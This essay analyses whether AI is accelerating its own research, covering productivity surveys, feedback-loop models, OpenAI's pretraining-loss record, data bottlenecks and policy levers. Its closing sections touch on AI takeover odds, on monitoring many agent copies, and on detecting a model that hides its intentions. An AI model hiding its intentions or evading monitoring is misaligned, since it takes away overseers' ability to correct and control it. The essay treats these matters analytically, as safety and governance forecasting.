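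Survey estimates of how much AI helps researchers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents said that AI had made them about three times as fast but had raised the value of their work only 1.4x to 2x. They put the gain in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x a year later. In a separate review, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, objecting to the survey's sample size and to the framing and level of detail of its questions.

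Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions, but it can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried several economic models, all of which implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' productivity. This holds only if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which Anthropic doubts. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR also disagree with the conclusion.

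Anthropic's R&D Automation Index also measures how much of the company's research its AI is in charge of. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal records to estimate that 26% of its AI research and development had reached AL4 by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint reports that more than 90% was at AL3 or above, where AI at least works closely with people, and that none had reached AL5.

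The index measures who leads the work, so it doesn't give a speedup. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged, research would run only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the other tasks, or smaller, because people still have to check its work. The rapid rise since February is more informative than the 26%, and is consistent with METR's view that AI became the main cause of the acceleration only later.

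To compare these reports with METR's 1.9x, we need to know how much a speedup in labor adds to overall progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In the base example, with research compute on its usual trend, this gives:

| Reported labor speedup | Speedup in algorithmic progress | Speedup in overall progress |
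|---|---|---|
| 1.6x (an outside estimate for engineering, spring 2026) | 1.3x | 1.1x |
| 2x (value of work in METR's survey, March 2026) | 1.5x | 1.2x |
| 4x (a figure from Anthropic, spring 2026) | 2.1x | 1.5x |
| 12x (Anthropic's Slack polls, October 2026) | 3.9x | 2.3x |

The 1.6x estimate of how much faster engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic were working comes from *My picture of the present in AI*. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers the 4x figure very unlikely if taken literally. It would mean that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its technical staff work four hours for every hour that passed, including in meetings.

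An overall speedup of 1.9x would require a labor speedup of about 7.5x, or perhaps 10x after allowing for ideas getting harder to find, which is Cotra's estimate. The October polls are therefore roughly consistent with METR's result. But this is weak confirmation, because the conversion between labor speedup and overall speedup depends heavily on the weight given to labor, and METR had already seen the polls when it reached its judgment. The speedups reported in spring were much lower, and most were too small to cancel the slowdown in the base example. Canceling it would require a labor speedup of about 2.4x even if algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute growth.

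### Whether the loop is strong enough

Naam, who expects parallel agents to stop helping much on harder problems, estimates that the feedback loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. One way to check this is to work backward from how fast algorithms improved before AI did much of the research. Suppose experiment compute grew 4x a year, staff grew 1.6x and both counted equally. Research effort then grew about 2.5x a year. Dividing the growth of algorithms by the growth of effort, both in doublings, gives the strength of the loop:

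| Past algorithmic progress | Efficiency doublings per doubling of research effort | Efficiency doublings per doubling of AI labor, with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x a year | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 1.6x a year | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 3x a year | 1.18 | 0.59 |
| 6x a year | 1.93 | 0.97 |
| 10x a year | 2.48 | 1.24 |

The loop sustains itself without new chips if its strength, shown in the last column, is at least 1. A loop 5 to 10 times too weak has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. That fits the low estimates of algorithmic progress, which include only improvements to the core learning algorithm. With progress of 3x a year, the loop falls short by less than a factor of two, and with 6x it almost exactly reaches the threshold.

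So Naam's estimate looks too pessimistic if the usual measurements of algorithmic progress are right. Epoch AI notes that some earlier analyses of an intelligence explosion used rates of software progress that were too low, and that correcting them makes an explosion more likely. But it also notes that these analyses ignored innovations that work best in large training runs. If past gains needed growing training runs, AI researchers with fixed compute could not repeat them, and the figures in the last column are too high. Epoch AI doesn't think the evidence is enough to tell which correction matters more.

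METR's assessment can't settle the disagreement either, because a year of faster progress could come from a weak loop or a strong one, especially if AI assistance was improving quickly that year. Even in a weak loop, progress speeds up when AI suddenly adds a lot of research labor. It then slows as the remaining ideas get harder to find, unless AI keeps adding more labor.

Economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas object that each further unit of AI progress takes more research than the last. This seems right, but progress slows down only if the research required grows faster than the supply of research. In the strong loop above, each doubling of efficiency takes 59% more research than the one before, but the amount of AI labor grows by 100%, so progress still speeds up.

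Revenue has kept up with rising costs so far. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in early 2026. Companies can spend that revenue on more chips. The objection is stronger when compute growth slows, at least if a chip shortage is the cause. A company that can't buy enough chips at any reasonable price can't overcome rising costs by spending more, so it has to rely on AI making better use of the chips it already owns.

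Cunningham, Whitfill and their co-authors break the loop into separate effects and multiply them to get its overall strength. The effect they consider most uncertain is how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress. An acceleration could end because companies lack data, compute for training or inference, or room for more experiments. It could also end because models get better at AI research without getting much better at anything else, which would leave a company with excellent automated researchers and still some way from superintelligence.

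The model is therefore a list of ways the loop might fail. In their note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham say the evidence for each limit is not overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. They describe their estimates of the individual effects as very loose and a first draft.

In its assessment, METR found no evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. But METR isn't confident in this finding, because its view of these limits changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind the finding. And because Anthropic's supply of chips was growing fast, the finding is a poor guide to what would happen if compute growth slowed.

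### The same help with fewer chips

Tadepalli mainly argues that METR attributes too much of the acceleration to AI. If AI makes researchers several times as productive, they have more ideas to test, and Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. After counting this extra compute as a separate cause, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, but not faster growth in experiment compute. The argument's main weakness is that Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, and outsiders don't have the figures to check it.

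If Tadepalli is right, slower compute growth would take away much of the benefit of AI research labor. Suppose AI triples a company's research labor, and the company also triples its research compute relative to the old trend. Under Greenblatt's formula, algorithmic progress would then be three times as fast as before. If research compute only stays on trend, the same AI labor would make progress 1.8 times as fast.

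In the base example, suppose compute growth falls to 2x a year and half of algorithmic progress depends on compute growth. Without help from AI, algorithms would improve 2.3x a year and superintelligence would arrive in 9.1 years. If AI sped up algorithmic research by 1.8x, algorithms would improve about 4.5x a year and superintelligence would arrive in 6.3 years. AI would then cancel most of the delay, provided that its help keeps growing enough to compensate as new ideas get harder to find.

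That date is only about nine months later than the original forecast of 5.6 years, but that forecast did not include any speedup from AI. If compute had kept growing 4x a year and researchers had received the extra chips, superintelligence would have arrived in about three years. The slowdown would therefore still delay it by more than three years.

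## Finding the cause of a slowdown in algorithmic progress

Suppose next year's estimate of algorithmic progress is 3x a year instead of 6x. With compute growing 4x a year and a gap of six orders of magnitude, a lasting fall to 3x would delay superintelligence by a little over a year. If progress recovered after twelve months, the delay would be less than three months. If researchers had measured the wrong thing, there would be no delay. A forecaster therefore needs to know why the estimate fell before changing the predicted date.

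At least seven causes could produce the same disappointing estimate:

| Cause | What else would happen | Would it last? | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas are running out | Each gain takes more work, even at companies with plenty of chips | Probably, until someone finds a new kind of method | Later |
| Experiments lack compute | Companies with more chips keep improving | As long as the shortage does | Later, unless the forecast already includes the shortage |
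| Data or training environments are scarce | Progress stalls mainly on tasks whose results are hard to check | Perhaps for years | Later, especially for superintelligence |
| Effort has moved to a stage the measure misses | Some other measure speeds up | Until the effort moves back | None, or earlier |
| The benchmark is saturated | Harder tests still separate the best models | Until researchers replace the benchmark | None |
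| Results are secret or models unreleased | People with inside access report faster progress than public data show | Until the company releases them | None, or earlier |
| Developers are holding back | Companies postpone training runs or move chips to other work | As long as they choose | Later, by no more than the length of the pause |

### When progress continues out of sight

Saturation is usually the easiest of these to recognize. It caused the very wide error range on Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, and it looks like a plateau on a test with a fixed maximum. Capability indices are less vulnerable because researchers can add harder tests, but their results still depend on which tests they include. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index includes more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch AI's index. If so, a slowdown in mathematics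 alone would affect Epoch AI's index more.

Some improvements never appear in an efficiency estimate because they are not mainly ways to reach an old score with less compute. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes gives the examples of reasoning at length, handling images and using tools. If a company's researchers spent a year on these, an efficiency measure could show little progress even though the company's products improved a lot.

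Public data also leave out models that companies keep to themselves. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument was no longer plausible once METR added the unreleased models. If companies guard their methods more closely, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's report, followers will catch up more slowly. An estimate of progress based on many developers' models will then fall even if the best company is improving as fast as before.

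Deliberate restraint can look the same from outside. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes three examples from Anthropic in 2026:

- The company held back the release of Mythos from February to June, although the capability already existed. It announced the model in April and called it too dangerous for the public.
- It moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, which is a real delay of at least six weeks.
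- It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research aimed at making later models more capable. This should cost much less than 14 days of progress, because researchers can keep using the previous model.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin. But it accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic also disclosed it in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Even if the reported six-week delay is real, it is far smaller than the uncertainty in any forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. It would matter more if such delays became routine and competitors adopted them too.

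### When research itself slows

Finding out whether ideas are running out requires measuring how much work it takes to find them. The NanoGPT speedrun, a volunteer contest to train a small model quickly, offers a rough baseline. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, and most of that time went into ideas that failed. The contest's 33-fold speedup equals about 350 successive gains of 1%, so it took roughly 5,600 hours, or three years of full-time work for one person. We can't tell from the average whether the hours needed per gain have been rising. If the next few gains took 40 hours each, with the same chips and equally skilled people, that would suggest good ideas had become scarcer, at least for this small task.

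Some kinds of improvement, such as the one-off optimizations Byrnes describes, have hard limits, but other kinds can still yield gains after those run out. A reply to Byrnes, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, attributes about a twofold efficiency gain to Muon alone, a newer optimizer, which is as much as the field gained from an earlier switch between two standard optimizers.

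A real shortage of ideas could also end suddenly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, notes that deep learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year before a model with a pretraining loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027. The analogy is loose, because pretraining research depends on experiments and so moves more slowly than mathematics, but it is a good reason not to assume that one year of slow progress will continue indefinitely.

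A shortage of experiment compute should slow companies less if they have more chips per researcher. Surveys could also help detect a shortage. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute to keep frontier coding agents for three months. If OpenAI repeated the question and the answer fell to 10%, either compute would have become more valuable to researchers or the agents less useful, and measuring the agents' success separately could help tell which. If forecasters have already lowered their forecast of algorithmic progress because compute growth is slowing, lowering it again for this shortage would count the same effect twice.

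Algorithmic progress can also slow because researchers move to other work. The same survey report records a 77% rise in documented weeks of safety and alignment work at OpenAI between January and September 2026, partly because existing staff switched to it. That wouldn't necessarily slow capabilities research, since the company also hired people, but a larger shift could.

### OpenAI's flat years

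The best documented case comes from OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, published in November 2026. On a fixed sample of the company's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

Models became much more capable in the same period. Lee cites METR's estimates that GPT-4 could complete tasks that take a human programmer 4 minutes, o1 tasks that take 40 minutes, and GPT-5 tasks that take 3 hours. The estimate for GPT-5.2 was about 6 hours, about 90 times GPT-4's.

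When Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's capability index in December, the mismatch was plain, as the figures reported by IT之家 show:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict code almost equally well before reinforcement learning, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had more pretraining than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, so larger runs still helped. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning helped more. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet followed the same pattern, with nearly identical losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140.

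The measured trend is flat mainly because effort moved to a stage of training that the measure doesn't cover. This shift explains how the models could improve without lower loss, but not why pretraining didn't improve, since OpenAI could in principle have improved both stages.

Pretraining methods may still be improving when loss is flat, because loss also depends on compute. Suppose one model uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP and a later one reaches the same loss with 5 × 10^24. Methods have become four times as efficient, but a chart of loss against release date shows a horizontal line. The chart would look the same if the later model had used 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which would mean that methods had become worse. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for a version of OpenAI's chart with training FLOPs on the horizontal axis, which would distinguish these cases. OpenAI hasn't published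 the FLOP figures.

### The sevenfold acceleration

Loss then began to fall faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two connected straight lines to OpenAI's data, excluding the company's latest internal model. The first line falls by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026. The second falls by about 0.156 a year, about 7.1 times as fast.

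The ratio is sensitive to the earlier rate of decline because that rate is small. If it had been 0.044 a year, the same 2026 data would give an acceleration of 3.5x. The second line also covers less than a year of releases. The recent fall remains, but these are both reasons to treat "seven times" as a description of this chart rather than a multiplier for AI progress.

Scaling laws would lead us to expect the opposite pattern. These are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that relate loss to compute:

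loss = floor + *k* × (effective compute)^(−*α*)

The floor is the part of the text that no model could predict, while *k* and *α* are constants. Each tenfold increase in effective compute removes the same fraction of the loss above the floor. As that remainder shrinks, the same fraction of it becomes a smaller drop. Here is an example with an invented floor of 0.50, in which each tenfold increase removes a quarter of the remainder:

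| Effective compute relative to start | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 0.400 | 0.900 | |
| 10x | 0.300 | 0.800 | 0.100 |
| 100x | 0.225 | 0.725 | 0.075 |
| 1,000x | 0.169 | 0.669 | 0.056 |

If effective compute grows steadily, the line on a chart of loss should therefore gradually flatten. Under these invented numbers, a decline of 0.022 a year from a loss of 0.90 means that effective compute is growing only about 1.5x a year, while a decline of 0.156 means it is growing more than 20x a year. These growth rates aren't estimates, because OpenAI doesn't know the real floor. But the example shows that the acceleration requires a large change in the growth of training compute, in the quality of the methods, or in both.

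gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a fairly ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model with the internal name Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company also had far more chips than its recent pretraining runs had needed. It could fix its problems, apply all the improvements it had saved up, and then train several larger models in quick succession. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for the largest runs, which usually take three or four.

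OpenAI mostly agrees with gw's explanation. It attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute and less to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. This makes gw's explanation the best starting point. If it is right, some of the progress recorded in the steep months was made during the flat years.

If so, the average rate over the whole period may be more informative than the slope of either line. The two slopes in METR's analysis imply a total fall of about 0.19 in the four years to November 2026, or nearly 0.05 a year. That is about twice the earlier rate and a third of the later one.

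The next few models should help to decide between the explanations. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. It would reach that range from 0.76 in five or six months at the recent pace, but would need well over a year at the average pace. If the loss kept falling at the recent pace through 2027, stored-up research would be hard to accept as the explanation, and AI's own contribution would become a much more likely cause.

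The acceleration in loss also doesn't seem to have produced a sevenfold acceleration in capability. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 154 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 (Epoch AI, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*) to 166 for GPT-6 Astra by mid-September 2026 (Epoch AI, *AI software progress*). That is a little over 14 points a year, almost exactly Epoch AI's trend since the first reasoning models. OpenAI's models improved somewhat faster, gaining 14 points in about nine months. The scores have error ranges of several points, which could hide a moderate speedup but not a sevenfold one.

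### Whether the shape of the curve is real

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's chart is an artifact of measurement. thezvi thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

Part of the apparent slowdown may be an artifact of a change in tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear whether the chart corrects for this. Loss is averaged per token, and longer tokens are harder to predict because each contains more information. If the new tokenizer uses longer tokens, the reported loss can rise even when the model is no worse. For example, if it splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.86 with the old tokenizer, and an uncorrected chart would understate progress after GPT-4.

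An uncorrected tokenizer switch would make the early decline look too slow and the sevenfold ratio too high, but it wouldn't create the recent fall. A change before GPT-4o doesn't affect comparisons among later models that share GPT-4o's tokenizer, and the flat line continued for another year and a half. As far as outsiders know, the 2026 models use the same tokenizer too.

The test set is small, so a few unusual files could strongly affect the average. Since every model is tested on the same files, much of this error should cancel out when comparing two models, but not if newer models are better at just those files. The files are also all one company's code. An AI developer that added more code to its training data could lower the loss on these files by more than it improved the model's predictions of other text.

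Microsoft's MAI-2 base model provides a partial check. Its loss is 0.819 on the same test with the same tokenizer, which Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, says is close to GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another developer can evidently reach similar values, so they don't depend on a quirk of OpenAI's training runs. But MAI-2 is only one model, and both companies may train on a lot of code. A stronger test would use several kinds of text and measure loss per byte, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. If the break in early 2026 also appeared in that test, Ord's worry would be much weaker.

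### What a reader in 2025 should have concluded

Nobody outside OpenAI had the loss record in 2025, but there was plenty of similar evidence. In late 2024, Bloomberg and The Information reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed with recent large training runs. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* describes reports that Orion, OpenAI's intended successor to GPT-4, was better than earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Anthropic had promised Claude 3.5 Opus by the end of 2024 and then removed the date from its website.

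In December, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told a large AI conference that the era of pretraining was ending because developers had run out of internet data. In Lee's *Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models*, Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, pointed out that Sutskever had spoken only of the end of pretraining "as we know it", meaning the easy scaling that used ever more internet text.

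The research firm SemiAnalysis gave a competing account of the missing models. It reported that Claude 3.5 Opus had performed well, and that Anthropic had used it to generate training data and judge outputs for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its older Opus model and $15 for Sonnet, so a Sonnet with most of a larger model's ability was much easier to sell. Someone who counted only released models could have mistaken the absence of Claude 3.5 Opus for a failure to improve.

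By October 2025, Transformer was also describing a physical limit. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of that year. Another hundredfold jump like the earlier ones would have tied up around half of them for three months, leaving too few for customers and experiments. A hundredfold increase every two years would require ten times as many chips each year, which he considered unrealistic. Transformer called the result a pause rather than a halt.

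The evidence was enough to reject the claim that AI progress had stalled. Models' time horizons were growing faster than before, companies were still adding chips, and a visible new method accounted for the gains. There was also good evidence for three of the causes in the table, namely that effort had moved elsewhere, that compute was scarce for giant runs, and that companies were keeping some large models to themselves, but none of these justified a much later date for superintelligence.

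The evidence available in 2025 was not enough to predict what happened next. It was reasonable to think that pretraining might have run short of data or ideas, and reinforcement learning might also have used up its easiest gains before pretraining recovered. The sensible conclusion was to leave the central estimate for the arrival of superintelligence about where it was and widen the range in both directions. Superintelligence could arrive later if both stages slowed, or earlier if pretraining progress resumed while reinforcement learning kept improving. The 2026 results were closer to the second case.

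Someone who had seen only OpenAI's private loss data in 2025 would have made a worse forecast than someone who had only tried the models. Loss was nearly constant, so the arrival formula would have given a date for superintelligence that was decades away, or no date at all.

### Skills without an answer key

Researchers could also miss a real slowdown, because loss and benchmark scores could keep improving while progress stalls on skills they hardly cover. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* sets out an argument that scarce training data could cause such a stall.

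Developers can make almost unlimited practice material for mathematics and coding. A model writes problems and attempts solutions, a program checks them, and the correct ones become training data. A program can't check a legal strategy or a decision about which research to fund in this way, so developers need experts to write examples, design practice environments, and judge the results.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks this will slow even the automation of AI research. The work includes coordinating dozens of research projects and running enormous computer clusters, and much of the necessary knowledge exists only in people's heads. Reed imagines every employee at the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and describing their work aloud. In his scenario, developers need months of recordings before they can begin, their first attempt to train on them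 fails, and they need still more time to learn how to use this new kind of data. Delays like these could lengthen a takeoff by several years.

Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, a company that builds training environments for AI companies, already sees the shortage. To train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text, Trajectory Labs needs experts in these attacks, but there are few to hire. McIntyre warns that rushing the work produces "slop".

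Tom Davidson is more optimistic, because people can learn from far less data than AI systems need. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less practice than Waymo's self-driving cars needed. If AI researchers found a similarly efficient learning method, it should work across many fields and might need only a small number of real examples. AI companies also have strong reasons to spend money on solving the problem. They already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and, by some estimates, use around 20% of their compute to generate data.

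Davidson and Reed disagree mainly about what automated researchers can do before they have the missing data. Davidson expects them to find the efficient learning method, which would then remove the shortage. Reed thinks they will be weak at precisely this kind of invention. People learn efficiently, which shows that it is possible but not that AI will find a way to do it in a few months, so Reed's doubt about the timing is reasonable. That doubt is a weaker reason to expect no progress, since human researchers are working on the same problem and models can already help with much of the coding.

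Recent measurements only partly fit the data argument. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three capability measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth, which was based on an unusual machine learning test called WeirdML. A program can score WeirdML, so its tasks aren't hard to check. But models get only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup that companies hadn't focused on in training. The result suggests that progress is fastest where companies direct their training, but it doesn't show that they would fail elsewhere if they tried. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

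OpenAI's breakdown of its own research shows that agents' success rates can differ widely between tasks even within one company. Its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. These differences may only reflect which tasks OpenAI worked on first. They would be evidence of a data shortage if the low rates persisted after OpenAI spent heavily on training for those tasks.

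A data shortage should delay some milestones more than others. A superhuman AI researcher needs expert skill in only one field, which many people at AI companies could teach it, while superintelligence needs expert skill in nearly every field. A forecaster who finds Reed convincing should therefore add more time between the two milestones than before the first.

### Checks in order

The following order starts with the checks that are cheapest and most likely to expose a false alarm:

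1. **Check the instrument.** Look for scores near the maximum, wider error ranges, or a change in the test set or tokenizer. If a harder test still separates new models from old ones, leave the date alone.
2. **Look at another stage of development.** Compare pretraining loss with a capability index and with time horizons. OpenAI's flat years would have failed to move a forecast at this point, because the other two were rising quickly.
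3. **Find out which models are missing.** Ask whether evaluators with inside access see the same slowdown, and whether companies have postponed releases. If the newest unreleased models are well ahead, the slowdown is in what the public can see.
4. **Account for training compute.** The same score from a smaller run is an improvement in methods. A slowdown that disappears after this correction belongs in the forecast's compute growth, not in its algorithmic progress.
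5. **Look for deliberate delays.** Add the announced length of a pause, and reduce it if competitors are still training. Don't treat it as a permanently lower growth rate.
6. **Compare companies with different supplies of chips.** If those with more experiment compute keep improving their own methods and the rest fall behind, compute is the likely cause. Copying can hide this for a while, since a company short of chips can adopt its competitors' methods.
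7. **Separate tasks by how easy they are to check.** If progress continues in mathematics and coding but stops elsewhere despite heavy spending on experts and training environments, data is probably limiting it.
8. **Measure what each new gain costs.** If the earlier checks find nothing, see whether researchers need steadily more time and compute for the same improvement. The case that ideas are running out is strongest when this happens at several companies, in both pretraining and reinforcement learning, for longer than one generation of models.

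## Judging what each growth pattern means for human control

Two forecasters can agree on the year superintelligence will arrive and still disagree about how well people could control it. One may expect training runs to keep growing, while the other expects years of little progress and then a new method that works on chips companies already own. These patterns differ in how much warning outsiders get, how many developers can follow, what a government could limit, and how long safety researchers have to study one level of capability before the next arrives. Each level here is defined as ten times the effective compute of the one before.

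| Growth led by | Warning for outsiders | Who could follow | What a government could limit | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Often years, from chip orders and construction | Few developers, since each needs a similar fleet | Chips, data centers, large training runs | Over a year per level at moderate growth |
| Algorithms | Little, unless companies disclose their progress | Many, once the methods spread | Experiment compute, the use of AI in research | The same on average, but less if AI speeds up research |
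| Inference capacity | Chip sales are visible, but their use isn't | Anyone with the model and enough chips | The number of agents, including those inside AI companies | Long for studying the model, short for learning to monitor all its copies |
| A breakthrough after a stall | Almost none, and the stall looks reassuring | Every developer with a large fleet that learns the method | Mostly what existing rules already cover | A few months, possibly for more than one level |

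### Warning, followers and limits

Companies can't easily hide growth led by compute. A very large data center takes two or three years to build and needs permits, power contracts and chips from a handful of suppliers. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats this narrow supply chain as significant leverage for anyone who wants to restrain AI. But outsiders can learn from the buildings only how much a company could do. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, points out that a data center training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

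Growth led by algorithms can be as gradual as growth led by compute. If compute grows 4x a year and algorithms improve 1.5x a year, each level takes about 15 months, and it takes the same time if the two rates are swapped.

Whether progress comes from compute or algorithms makes a large difference to who can catch up. Suppose a developer has a tenth of the compute that today's best model required, gets no more, and can copy every new method. If algorithms improve 1.5x a year, it needs almost six years to match today's best model. At 4x a year, it needs 20 months. At 16x, the median catch-up rate in MIRI's data, it needs ten months, though that rate includes distillation from larger models. A government trying to limit a dangerous capability to a few actors would have much less time under algorithm-led growth, even if the best models improved no faster.

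When growth comes mainly from inference capacity, companies run more copies of the same model or let each copy reason for longer. Safety researchers can study that model for a long time, but any flaw they miss is present in every copy. After two years of the growth described earlier, the installed chips could run almost 11 times as many agents, and a company would need almost 11 times as much monitoring to check each one as closely as before.

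A tax could limit this kind of growth. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes one on running AI systems above a certain capability, mainly to slow the loss of jobs. If the tax applied only to sales, it would miss the agents that matter most for human control, the ones doing research inside AI companies.

A breakthrough after a stall is the hardest pattern to prepare for, because the chips it needs (the compute overhang) are already installed. OpenAI's flat years are a mild example, since they ended in a rapid fall in pretraining loss. Outsiders who took those years as a sign of safety would have had only a few months to change their minds.

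### Whether a later arrival is safer

A delay can leave more chips waiting for the next good idea. To see how much this matters, suppose methods stop improving for three years and larger training runs stop helping. Companies keep buying chips anyway. Then someone finds a method that makes large runs worthwhile again, and a company devotes the same share of its fleet to training as before the stall. In the base example, effective compute normally grows 12x a year, so the extra chips are worth this much normal progress:

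| What happens to the chips during the stall | Increase over three years | Normal progress available at once |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet grows 4x a year | 64x | 20 months |
| Fleet grows 2x a year | 8x | 10 months |
| Chip sales stay flat | 3x | 5 months |

In the first row, the stall delays superintelligence by three years, and the extra chips shorten that delay by 20 months, so superintelligence arrives 16 months later than it would have without the stall. But 20 months of progress now happens in one training run, which may take three or four months. If the new method also improves efficiency, the jump is larger.

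The cause of a delay therefore matters for safety. Slower chip purchases postpone superintelligence and leave fewer chips available if a breakthrough comes. A shortage of ideas postpones it while the stock of chips keeps growing. A legal pause on large training runs could have the same effect if companies kept buying chips during it.

Limits on compute don't automatically cause such a jump. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit leads to rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly or someone evades it, and only if progress can then largely catch up to where it would have been without the limit. A government could avoid a sudden end by raising the limit in steps. Catching up may also be slow, since engineers who haven't trained a very large model for years would have to solve at once the problems they would otherwise have met one at a time. But companies short of compute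 have a strong reason to look for efficient methods, and some of those methods would also work with more compute when the limit ended.

People who want to slow AI development now mostly argue that nobody can yet stop it safely. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026), a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He would probably slow down until security, governance and risk management are good enough to make it possible to stop later, when stopping matters most.

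The main objection, raised in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, is that nobody knows when the critical period will come. A pause that starts too early may be spent on work that isn't very useful yet, and it also prevents people from learning when the critical period is. The essay favors adjustable brakes, such as a cap on compute that rises at a rate regulators can change. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, similarly calls it a blunder to halt AI and then resume from a worse position. He prefers "pacing", or choosing how fast development goes, but admits that nobody has settled what this would involve.

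Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* doubts that preventing an intelligence explosion should be the focus of AI safety. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan point out that slowing AI would also slow progress on things like new cures, so they want the United States to build the ability to slow down before deciding whether to use it.

How much a delay helps also depends on what people do with it. In 2026 OpenAI asked about a quarter of its production engineers to concentrate on safety work, according to Xataka's *Anthropic y OpenAI dicen haber levantado el pie del acelerador*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring that year, with more than 100 to follow, and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. These figures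 measure effort. They don't measure whether anyone could now detect a model that was hiding its intentions, the kind of result that would make extra time valuable.

A later arrival of superintelligence is probably safer if it comes from slower chip growth or from limits that rise gradually. It is much less reassuring if algorithmic progress has stalled while chip fleets are still growing several-fold a year.

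### Legal thresholds counted in FLOP

Lawmakers chose training compute as a trigger because a developer can calculate it before a run begins. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold.

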